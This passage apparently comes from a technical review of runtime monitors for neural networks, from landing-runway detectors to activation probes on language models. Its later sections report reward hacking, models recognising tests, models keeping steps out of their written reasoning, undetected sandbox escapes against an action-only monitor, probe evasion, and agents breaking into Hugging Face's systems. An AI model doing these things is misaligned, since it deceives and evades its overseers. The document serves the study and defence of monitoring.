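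Studies of image classifiers have made this kind of comparison using sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a dictionary of features by gradient descent, where the features play the same role as atoms. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder at each of several layers and compared an image's features with the average for the predicted class. On a vision transformer, this monitor detected eight sets of unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. On ResNet-50, an older type of network, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.896 and 0.893.

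The monitor computes its score without using the features' names. GPT-5.5, a vision-language model, named each feature from the images that activated it most. It then checked whether the active features matched new pictures, and found matches more often for familiar pictures than for unfamiliar ones. This is some evidence that the names are accurate, but the same model wrote and checked them.

*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) reports that when a classifier mistook an unfamiliar image for a plant pot, the image activated the features typical of plant pots, but more weakly than a real one would. A monitor that only checks whether features are present, as the OOMS score does with its on/off values, could miss this difference. In the landing task, for example, a road with white borders might weakly activate the runway-edge atom and still count as having it. Valentin and colleagues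 mention that a detector based on activation strengths also works, but they chose on/off values because the resulting detector is simpler to fit and interpret.

The monitor of Oh and colleagues compares the relative strengths of the predicted class's main features. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it wrongly accepted 41.0% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 43.4% for the best alternative. On a different kind of transformer, it wrongly accepted 44.0%, compared with 41.4% for the best alternative. Together, the two studies suggest that sparse features detect unfamiliar images about as well as the best opaque methods, and sometimes slightly better; their main advantage is that they help explain the monitor's decisions.

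One study of named features does try to detect prediction errors. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) translated the activations of a ten-class image classifier into the representation space of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Their monitor takes 18 concepts, such as "wheels", "ears" and "metallic", and checks which concept in each pair is closer to the image. For example, an image of a truck should be closer to "wheels" than to "ears". The monitor then compares the results with typical patterns for correct and incorrect predictions. It detected misclassifications with an accuracy of about 80%.

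Hu and colleagues also looked for the source of each misclassification. In about 40% of cases, the activations indicated the wrong class. In the other 60%, CLIP could identify the right class from the translated activations, and the fault was in the classifier's last step. A monitor that only checks for the right features would tend to accept these last-step errors. They may be less common in the landing network because its last step is very small, but the OOMS experiment did not measure this.

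### Whether the atoms would survive retraining

A safety argument might state that the monitor checks for threshold markings using one particular atom. If rerunning K-SVD produced different atoms, engineers would have to inspect and name the new ones. Valentin and colleagues list stability across retraining as an open question. In their five runs, the AUROC hardly changed and the number of selected atoms varied by about six, but they did not test whether each run produced the same features.

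Results for sparse autoencoders suggest that small dictionaries are fairly stable. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found matches across training runs for 91.8% of the features in dictionaries of 512, the size used in the landing study. At that rate, about three of the detector's 34 atoms would have no counterpart after a new run. Larger dictionaries were less stable. The same paper found matches for 54.5% of the features in dictionaries of 32,768. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on the same activations of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point, and 30% of the features recurred.

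The features that do not recur may also matter less. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), stable features carry most of the information relevant to the model's predictions. Unstable features tend to lie within a region of activation space that does recur, but each run divides that region differently. A monitor could therefore check for activity anywhere in the region instead of relying on one feature.

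It is uncertain whether K-SVD behaves the same way. The *DB-KSVD* paper found that its dictionaries scored about as well as sparse autoencoders on standard tests, including on DINOv2, but dictionaries with similar scores may not be equally stable. All these experiments kept the network fixed and retrained only the dictionary. Retraining the landing network changes the activations too, which is a harder test of stability.

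Valentin and colleagues acknowledge two other limits on how far their results extend. They studied only one task and one network design, and they have not yet analysed whether the dictionary has an atom for every feature that matters. The atoms leave up to a tenth of the variance unexplained, and the unexplained part could include a rare but important feature, such as the closure markings on a disused runway.

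### Rules about sequences of images

The OOMS detector judges each image separately, but many safety requirements concern order and duration. For example, a robot must not drop an object before it reaches the box. Engineers usually write such requirements in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Its basic statements normally refer to measured quantities such as position or speed. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead defines these statements by similarity to reference images.

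An encoder network turns each camera image into a vector, called an embedding. The engineer supplies reference images of a situation, such as a gripper holding an object, and the same encoder turns them into target vectors. The statement "the situation holds at time t" is true when

min over g of ‖ zₜ − z_g ‖ ≤ ε

where zₜ is the current embedding, the z_g are the targets and ε is a threshold. Some tasks use a different distance measure. Rules combine these statements with "not", "and", "until", G for "always" and F for "eventually". For instance, G(¬C) means that situation C never occurs, and F(A ∧ F B) means that A occurs and B occurs at the same time or later.

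In one example, p is the statement "the object is not grasped", and the rule G(p) requires p to always hold. For four consecutive images, the distances to the nearest reference image are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Subtracting each distance from ε, which is 0.409, gives margins of 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.018. The rule's margin is the smallest of these, and because it is negative, the monitor reports a violation at the fourth image, in which the robot has grasped the object. The shrinking margin also gives some warning before the violation.

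There are two ways to set the threshold ε from labelled recordings. One is to choose the ε with the highest F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed events against false detections. The other is conformal prediction, in which each calibration recording contributes one value, the largest distance at which the situation was present. With 40 recordings and an acceptable failure rate of 10%, ε is the 37th smallest of these values. For a new recording of the same kind, there is then at least a 90% probability that the monitor recognises every image in which the situation is present.

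This guarantee improves safety only if the situation is the hazard. In the rule G(p), p is the safe condition, so a looser ε makes the monitor slower to detect that the robot has grasped the object.

Kapoor and colleagues compared the monitor's answers with the true state in simulations and real recordings:

| Test | F1, embedding rules | F1, alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car, reaching a goal | 0.85 | none tested |
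| Simulated car, avoiding an obstacle | 0.80 | none tested |
| Simulated robot arms, average of three tasks | 0.82 | 0.79 and 0.75 |
| Real robot arms, average of five tasks | 0.81 | 0.39 |

For the simulated car's goal, the conformal threshold raised the share of true events detected from 83% to 93% but lowered the share of detections that were correct from 87% to 79%. For the simulated arms, the alternatives were two monitors that learn what successful embeddings look like. The average covers scores from 0.59 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for picking up and placing an object. For the real robots, the alternative was a two-billion-parameter vision-language model from 2024. It is far weaker than current models, so the large gap is little evidence of how today's models would compare.

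A further test on real robots shows how these rules can fail. It used 15 recordings in which a robot grasps an object and later releases it. The monitor detected every image in which the object had been released, but only 16% of its detections were right, because an open gripper looks much the same before a grasp as after a release. It still identified the order "grasp, then release" correctly in all 15 recordings, but every recording contained that order, so a monitor that always reported a release would have done the same.

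Kapoor and colleagues name this dependence on well-separated situations as a main limitation, along with the difficulty of explaining the embeddings in human terms. A reference image shows what the engineer had in mind, but a small distance from it could come from similar lighting rather than a similar grip. Atoms could make such rules more specific. For example, a landing rule might require the OOMS score to stay above its threshold from a given height until touchdown. If the score fell below it, the monitor could identify the missing feature. Neither study tests this combination.

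Embedding rules count as internal monitoring only if the encoder is part of the monitored network. For the real robots, the encoder came from a separate video model, so the monitor had no access to the activations of the network that controlled the arm. It could recognise an unwanted situation in the camera image, but not detect that the controller had misread an ordinary one.

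## Probes on the activations of language models

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers computes a vector of activations for every token. A landing monitor checks whether a prediction is close enough to the truth. Monitors on language models often have a different job, because an accurate answer can still be one that the developer does not want the model to give, such as working instructions for a cyberattack. They may check the user's requests, the model's text, or the model's actions as an agent, when it carries out a task by running programs and using other tools.

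Training a probe requires labeled examples, unlike K-SVD, which finds atoms without labels. Engineers choose a property to detect, collect examples with and without it, record the model's activations on both, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart.

### From activations to one score

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For token j, with activation vector xⱼ, the score is

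sⱼ = w · xⱼ + b

where w contains the weights and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ from the OOMS score then squashes the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b and leaves the language model unchanged.

The label usually applies to a whole text, so the probe also needs a rule that combines the token scores into one. Suppose a model has only two activations per token, and training has produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1:

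| Token | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 1) | −2 |
| Second | (3, 1) | 4 |
| Third | (0, 2) | −3 |

The average score is −0.33, which the sigmoid turns into 0.42. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 accepts the text, because two ordinary tokens have cancelled out the suspicious one. The maximum score is 4, or 0.98 after the sigmoid, so a monitor that uses the maximum rejects the text.

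In 2025, Anthropic tested a compromise, a moving average in which each new value is half the current token's score plus half the previous value. Starting from zero, the three tokens give −1, 1.5 and −0.75, and the sigmoid turns the highest value, 1.5, into 0.82. A single high score counts for less than under the maximum rule, but several in a row count almost fully.

An attention probe learns how much each token should count. It has a second set of weights, q, and computes

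s = Σⱼ aⱼ (v · xⱼ), with aⱼ = exp(q · xⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q · xᵢ)

Here v has the role of w. The landing network's last step has the same form, with image patches in place of tokens.

### Very long prompts

The choice of rule matters most when the text is long. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, but the tests included prompts of typically around 900,000 tokens, in which any harmful request was a tiny part of a large body of ordinary code.

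| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The averaging probe failed for the same reason as in the three-token example, but with hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens instead of two. Taking the highest score instead makes false alarms more likely in long prompts, because every extra token is another chance of one. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a very high score, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger an alarm 59% of the time. The window probe reduces both problems by averaging over ten neighbouring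 tokens before it takes the maximum.

Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. The activations take up a lot of memory. For a model with 8,192 activations per token in each layer, one layer's activations for a 900,000-token prompt would fill about 15 gigabytes at two bytes per activation.

Other properties require a different way of combining information across tokens. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes to find conversations that could lead to significant harm, for instance because a user wants medical or investment advice. Whether the stakes are high often depends on the whole conversation. Probes that averaged over all tokens, with or without learned weights, generally did best, and those that took the maximum came close on only one set of medical dialogues.

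### Why a probe costs so little

A language model already computes its activations to produce the next token, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic. With 8,192 activations per token, a linear probe needs about 16,000 multiplications and additions, while a second model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 16 billion to read the same token. McKenzie and colleagues similarly report that probes need about a million times less computation than medium-sized models that read the text.

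How much a probe reduces computation depends on whether the activations are already available. An investigator who wants to probe last month's conversations has to run the model over them again unless somebody stored the activations. A company that uses a model through another company's online service usually cannot see the activations, but it can still have a second model read the text.

A probe can also give a score at every token, so a system can act before the model finishes writing. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, use activations this way to detect signs of cheating.

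### Probes compared with a second model

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 language model. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations. The six test sets came from other sources and contained mostly text written by people, so they measured how well the probes worked on data unlike their training data. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion weights that were given the same text, though larger models with good instructions did better.

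The gap is clearer when few false alarms are acceptable. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is good enough to work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. The team used GPT-4o to label the test conversations, dropped those it rated as ambiguous, and kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes ones. Both methods may perform worse on real traffic, which includes many borderline cases and probably a far smaller share of high-stakes conversations.

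The Gemini experiments compared probes and language models on several kinds of prompt. The table shows the window probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Prompts | Measure | Window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Short attacks with known jailbreaks | missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks over several turns | missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
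| Attacks that another model rewrote as stories | missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless questions about security | rejected | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The probe did better on known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and worse when the harmful purpose emerged gradually or lay inside a story. Kramár and colleagues also combined all their tests into one weighted error, which penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. They write that one of their probes outperforms every language model, but in their results that probe has an error of 2.50% and Gemini 2.5 Flash has an error of 2.04%. The difference is small and the uncertainty is wide, so "comparable", the word they use elsewhere in the paper, describes the results better.

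### Probes as the first filter

A probe takes little compute and a second model is more accurate on difficult cases, so developers combine them in a cascade. The probe checks every request and passes only the suspicious or uncertain ones to the second model. Suppose the probe passes on 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and the second model rejects 90% of the harmful requests it receives and 2% of the harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the cascade catches 81% of harmful requests and rejects only 0.1% of harmless ones, and the second model has to check only about one request in twenty. Used alone, the second model would catch 90% of harmful requests but reject 2% of harmless ones. The cascade catches fewer harmful requests because later stages never receive the ones the probe misses.

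In practice the errors are only partly independent. McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging the scores of a probe and a language model could beat either one alone, even when the language model was the weaker one, which suggests that they make different mistakes. In the Gemini experiments, a cascade accepted cases with low probe scores, rejected those with high scores, and sent only the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its weighted error was lower than that of Flash alone, although the error bars overlap, and its cost was about a fiftieth as high. Google DeepMind has since put probes for cyber misuse into the public version of Gemini. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes another cascade that includes linear probes. Its classifiers judge each response together with the conversation that led to it, because a response can look harmless in isolation.

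OpenAI uses a cascade to monitor its own models during development. It expanded this monitoring after some of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the following month, describes the expanded system. Classifiers on the activations run at every token a model generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs such as data theft or attempts to disable safeguards. If a breach of a critical security boundary is likely, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

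By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed the stages as activation probes ("layer 0"), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. The August post estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. Probes alone would use a tiny fraction of that, so the later stages must account for nearly all of it. The post gives no detection or false alarm rates for the probes, which outsiders would need to judge how well this first stage works.

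### Rules that combine several probes

A single probe for "fraud" has to learn one boundary for many different situations. Another approach, which *GAVEL* (2026) calls "rule-based safety", is to detect simpler concepts separately and combine them with explicit rules. A hypothetical rule would flag a conversation if one detector finds someone impersonating a bank and another finds a request for a password. A lesson on banking or a password reset would trigger only one of the detectors, so the rule would not flag it.

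Requiring both concepts reduces false alarms but increases misses. If each detector catches 90% of relevant cases and gives false alarms on 5% of others, and the detectors' errors are independent, the rule catches 81% of cases with both concepts and raises false alarms on 0.25% of cases with neither. A reviewer can also read the rule and test each detector separately, which partly answers Dario and colleagues' objection to opaque rules.

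### New data and disputed labels

A probe can learn a shortcut from its training examples. The high-stakes probe flagged a harmless question from someone who had collected a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". It also missed dangerous requests with ethical-sounding language, such as a call for "responsible money laundering". The team had filtered the training data because GPT-4o's first attempts at it relied too heavily on certain words, but some shortcuts remained.

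Labelled examples from the setting where a probe will be used improve it a great deal. Adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the new setting improved McKenzie and colleagues' probes, and with more examples the probes outperformed the best language model. A developer can easily repeat this as use of the model changes, provided that someone labels the new cases. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes another method, in which the monitor first gives the model a description of what to check for, then applies the probe to the resulting activations. This improved accuracy most when training examples were few or differed from the test data, but the model has to do extra processing for every check.

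Labels for these probes are harder to obtain than labels for a landing network, whose errors anyone with the runway's coordinates can measure in pixels. A student, a security engineer or a criminal could use the same words to ask how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Kramár and colleagues had security experts label such questions as harmless, but the experts were judging only the text because the data did not include the users' intent. A probe trained on these labels can learn which requests experts would refuse, but not which users are lying about their reasons if nothing in the conversation distinguishes them.

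When another model supplies the labels, the probe may learn to predict that model's labels rather than the correct ones. McKenzie and colleagues raise this possibility about GPT-4o's labels. In their checks, people's labels agreed substantially with GPT-4o's, and sometimes more than with each other's, so GPT-4o's labels were at least reasonable. But people also disagreed with each other, so there is no fully reliable standard for measuring the probe's accuracy.

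### Cheating that the text may not show

McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous states can be detected only from activations. Reward hacking is a good place to look for such states, because the model's final answer can look like an honest solution. A model rewarded during training for completing a task may learn to obtain the reward without doing what the developer wanted, for example by finding the answer key or exploiting a fault in the grading program.

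Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) examined three of the most capable openly available models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common tests for agents. It reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and the test. Its broad definition of reward hacking includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution when the instructions require the model to solve the problem itself. The rates therefore do not mean that the models broke into anything in most attempts.

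To find an internal sign of this behaviour, the team wrote simple examples of code with and without cheating. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted the average for code without cheating from the average for code with it. The result is a direction in activation space, and activations far along it resemble those from the cheating examples. The team then searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activated the direction most strongly. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests even when this makes them slower in real use. Another described an image-translation program that hid information for itself in its output. Neither passage is an example of cheating code, which is good evidence that the direction represents something more general than a coding style.

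Goodfire reports that probes for this signal generalised well beyond their training data and detected cases that a language model monitoring the written reasoning missed. The company sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The comparison also depends on a reliable way to decide which attempts were hacks, since the text monitor cannot identify the ones it misses. Where a hack leaves an obvious trace, such as a program that prints the expected answers without computing them, a simple check of the output may work just as well.

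*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* studied agents in simulated households and online shops. Models that had learned to cheat in other tasks tended to cheat in these settings too, especially when the environment offered an easy substitute for the real goal. The study concludes that a monitor needs information about the decision the agent faces as well as activation signals. A high cheating score means more when the agent can access the grading program than when it has no way to cheat.

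### Turning activations into sentences

A probe answers only the question that its designers thought to ask. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method that needs no question in advance. It uses two copies of the language model:

1. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector h and writes a short text about it.
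2. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only this text and produces a vector ĥ.
3. Training changes both copies to reduce the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor never receives the original vector, so the text has to contain the information needed to rebuild it. The team measures success as the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared distance between the original and reconstructed vectors to the variance of the activations. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, 30% of the variance in the activations is missing from the reconstruction.

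This objective does not require the text to be readable or truthful, and the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To avoid this, the team first trained them on summaries of ordinary text and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from normal language. They also tested whether the explanations correspond to something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme about a carrot, and before it began the second line, the explanation mentioned "rabbit". The team changed the explanation to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, which is evidence of a causal but unreliable connection.

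Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one such case, the explanations called Russian the user's real first language well before the model wrote any Russian. This led the auditors to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. A probe could have detected the same state only if someone had already thought to train one for it.

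The audit also found cases in which the explanations indicated that the model represented a conversation as a test, although the model never wrote this. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would produce misleading test results. Nobody can directly check whether such an explanation is correct, so the team checked whether these explanations varied in frequency as expected. They were more common in test conversations than in real use, and less common after the team rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

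The explanations can also include made-up details. For instance, an explanation produced from a text about a royal dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so auditors look for repeated themes and confirm them by other means. The computing required is another obstacle to using the method as a runtime monitor. The verbaliser is as large as the monitored model, so writing 100 tokens of explanation for every token would take roughly 100 times as much computing as running the model itself. Auditors can avoid this by explaining only a few tokens.

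### Written reasoning as a signal to monitor

Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or a second model can read this text without training a probe, and may find a plan in it that nobody anticipated. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors given the reasoning detected misbehaviour better than monitors given only the actions, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

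But written reasoning is a kind of output. The model can leave a step out of the text and still compute it in its activations, and training can change what it writes without changing what it does. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, described monitoring written reasoning as promising, imperfect and possibly fragile.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) indicate that it is weakening. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports a decline in several of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor. In the accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some declined faster than the institute had expected. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026),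 gives results from three tests:

- **Solving problems without written steps.** GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes.
- **Leaving things out on request.** Recent models were better than earlier ones at keeping specified content out of their reasoning, but had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the test does not show how often they do this in normal use.
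- **Getting past a monitor that sees only actions.** The models had to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

The 45% excludes the 64% of trials in which Mythos refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its trials. The version of Mythos tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

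New model designs may further reduce written reasoning. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that part of OpenAI's Astra uses "recurrent depth", which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly. The model can do more computation on each token, so it needs to write down fewer steps. According to Tech Brew, OpenAI's chief scientist described the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring as "progressively diminishing".

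A probe can read a model's activations even when the model writes nothing down. Activations are therefore harder to withhold than text, but researchers have found that models can be trained so that probes miss what they are meant to detect. Probes would also be harder to build if models wrote down less of their reasoning. After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators used the agents' written reasoning to reconstruct what had happened. Without such text, engineers would have less evidence of what a model was trying to do, and so fewer reliable labels for training and testing probes.

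## Input, output and internal monitors tested on the same task

A fair comparison of monitors needs the same network, the same images and the same definition of an error. In a 2026 landing experiment, Dario and colleagues tested an ODD check, an image-property check and an internal monitor on one runway detector, and scored all three by the errors they caught.

### The runway detection experiment

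The detector is YOLOv5-n, a small, fast network that draws boxes around objects. It finds the runway in the full camera image, which is only the first stage of a landing system, so the experiment does not measure errors in the runway's corners or the aircraft's position. The team trained the detector on 6,410 LARD images of 22 runways, all from inside the landing cone. The 2,212 test images are synthetic. Each shows one of 79 other runways, and some of the images are from outside the cone.

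A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.7 of the total area the two boxes cover. A box of the right size can be shifted sideways by about 18% of its width and still pass. An image counts as an error if the detector misses the runway or draws any incorrect box.

The three monitors work in series. The ODD check on the landing cone runs first, then the image-property check on brightness, saturation, entropy and edges. If both accept the image, the detector runs, and a box monitor checks the activations behind each predicted box. The system uses a prediction only if all three monitors accept it. The box monitor reads only the last layer before the output, so the experiment provides no evidence about earlier layers.

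### Results on ordinary images

The table gives percentages of all test images, except in the last column, which follows from the others.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| ODD check | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Image-property check | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Internal monitor | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
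| ODD + image | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 21% |
| ODD + internal | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 27% |
| Image + internal | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 26% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

The internal monitor caught about as many errors as the input or output monitor, with less than half the false alarms. The gains ranged from 4.0% to 4.6%, or 88 to 102 images, so the differences between them could easily be due to chance, but the difference in false alarms is much too large to be explained that way.

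A monitor that rejected images at random would be right 20.2% of the time, because that is the detector's error rate. The ODD check and the image-property check did only slightly better. The ODD check did poorly partly because the scoring counts every correct prediction outside the cone as lost availability, even though the system is not meant to operate there. An aircraft that stays on its approach path would trigger few of these rejections.

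The internal monitor still missed four out of five errors. One likely reason is that it examines predicted boxes. *TRIM* (2026), which describes an activation monitor for laser-based detectors, notes that a missed object may leave no candidate box. The runway detector's precision (86.9%) and recall (78.1%) imply about 12 wrong boxes per 100 images. Since about 20 images in 100 contain an error, the detector must have drawn no box on at least eight of those 20. If the monitor accepts images without a box, it could have caught at most about 12 of the 20 errors.

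### How much the monitors complement each other

The three separate gains add up to 12.7%, but the monitors together caught 9.7% because some errors triggered more than one. Dario and colleagues take the small gap between these figures as evidence that the monitors are complementary.

Separately, the three monitors caught 23%, 20% and 20% of the errors. If their catches were independent, together they would miss 0.77 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 49% of the errors and catch the other 51%, or about 10.2% of all images. The actual figure is slightly lower. Three monitors that rejected images at random would overlap just as little, so a small overlap does not show that each monitor detects a different cause of error.

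A better test is to measure what each monitor adds to the other two. Adding the internal monitor caught errors on another 2.3% of images and wrongly rejected another 3.6%. Adding the image-property check also caught errors on another 2.3%, but wrongly rejected another 10.8%. About 17.6% of the image-property check's extra rejections were errors, the same as the error rate among the images the other two monitors had accepted, so on ordinary images the check did no better than rejecting at random.

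Monitors in series can only add rejections, so every gain in safety reduces availability. With all three monitors, the system rejects 41% of images, and errors reach the aircraft on 10.5% of images instead of 20.2%. If the system rejected 41% of images at random, errors would still reach the aircraft on 12.0%. Of the predictions the system accepts, 17.7% are wrong, compared with 18.1% for the internal monitor alone, which rejects only 11% of images. The team concludes that the monitored system's availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

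### Corrupted images

The team then altered the test images with extra brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three strengths. The ODD check cannot detect these changes, so only the other two monitors took part. These are the results at the highest strength, as percentages of all images:

| Corruption | Errors without a monitor | Image check: gain | Image check: cost | Internal: gain | Internal: cost |
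|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 60.5 | 60.5 | 39.5 | 20.4 | 9.8 |
| Defocus blur | 61.6 | 61.6 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 15.4 |
| Fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Frosted blur | 40.7 | 28.4 | 43.3 | 8.3 | 10.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

Under the strongest noise, the image-property check's safety gain and cost add up to 100%, which means that it rejected every image. Both figures are therefore misleading. The gain equals the whole error rate because the check rejected correct and wrong predictions alike, and the cost is only 18.4% because only 18.4% of predictions were correct.

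Rejecting everything is reasonable when four predictions in five are wrong, but at the lowest noise level the check rejected 99.8% of images even though the detector was right on 68%. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruptions are rare. That is a fair argument if the aircraft has another way to find its position.

The internal monitor did worse than random under noise. At the highest noise level, it rejected 6% of the wrong predictions and 46% of the correct ones. The predictions it rejected were correct 64% of the time, and those it accepted were correct 11% of the time. A plausible explanation is that noise often makes the detector miss the runway, so the monitor has no box to examine and can't reject the error. When the detector does find the runway, the noise may still push the activations outside their usual ranges, which would make the monitor reject a correct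 prediction.

The image-property check is also unreliable for some corruptions. Under medium-strength frosted blur, the detector made errors on 38.6% of images. The image-property check caught 6.0%, the internal monitor caught 6.2%, and the two together caught 11.2%.

### Internal features compared with output confidence

None of the three monitors used the detector's confidence. The detector discards boxes with a confidence below 0.695, but the team did not test a separate monitor based on confidence, so the experiment cannot show whether the internal monitor would outperform one.

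Research on image classifiers supplies this comparison. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested 20 scores on 77 sets of corrupted or unusual photographs. The table shows the average AUROC for detecting errors, as opposed to unfamiliar images, on three networks:

| Score | Computed from | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax value | Output | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
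| Energy | Output | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Nearest neighbours | Activations | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis after division by length | Activations | 0.456 | 0.802 | 0.786 |
| TrustScore | Activations | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| CANARY | Both | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

The largest softmax value beat every score computed from activations alone. TrustScore, which compares the distance to the predicted class with the distance to the nearest other class, came closest. The Mahalanobis score on activations divided by their length, which detected unfamiliar images best in Müller and Hein's comparison, was worse than guessing on one network.

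Shin and Kim attribute this to redundancy, because most activation distances measure how clearly an image belongs to its predicted class, and the softmax value already contains that information. Comparing an image with its predicted class instead of the whole training set raised an activation score's AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used the score alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with softmax.

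Their own method, CANARY, looks for what softmax leaves out. It removes the 512 directions in which the activations of correctly classified training images vary most. In what remains, it measures the distance to training images of the predicted class. It then converts this distance and the softmax value into percentiles, s_r and s_m, and combines them:

S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r

The weight w, which Shin and Kim tune on ordinary images, ranges from 0.70 to 0.95, so confidence makes up most of the score. The combination improved the AUROC by 0.001 to 0.009 on the three networks, with the largest gain on the network whose confidence was least reliable. Across five networks, it matched or beat softmax in 379 of 385 tests, and its largest loss was 0.0002. The combination cannot detect a confident error whose activations are typical of the wrong class.

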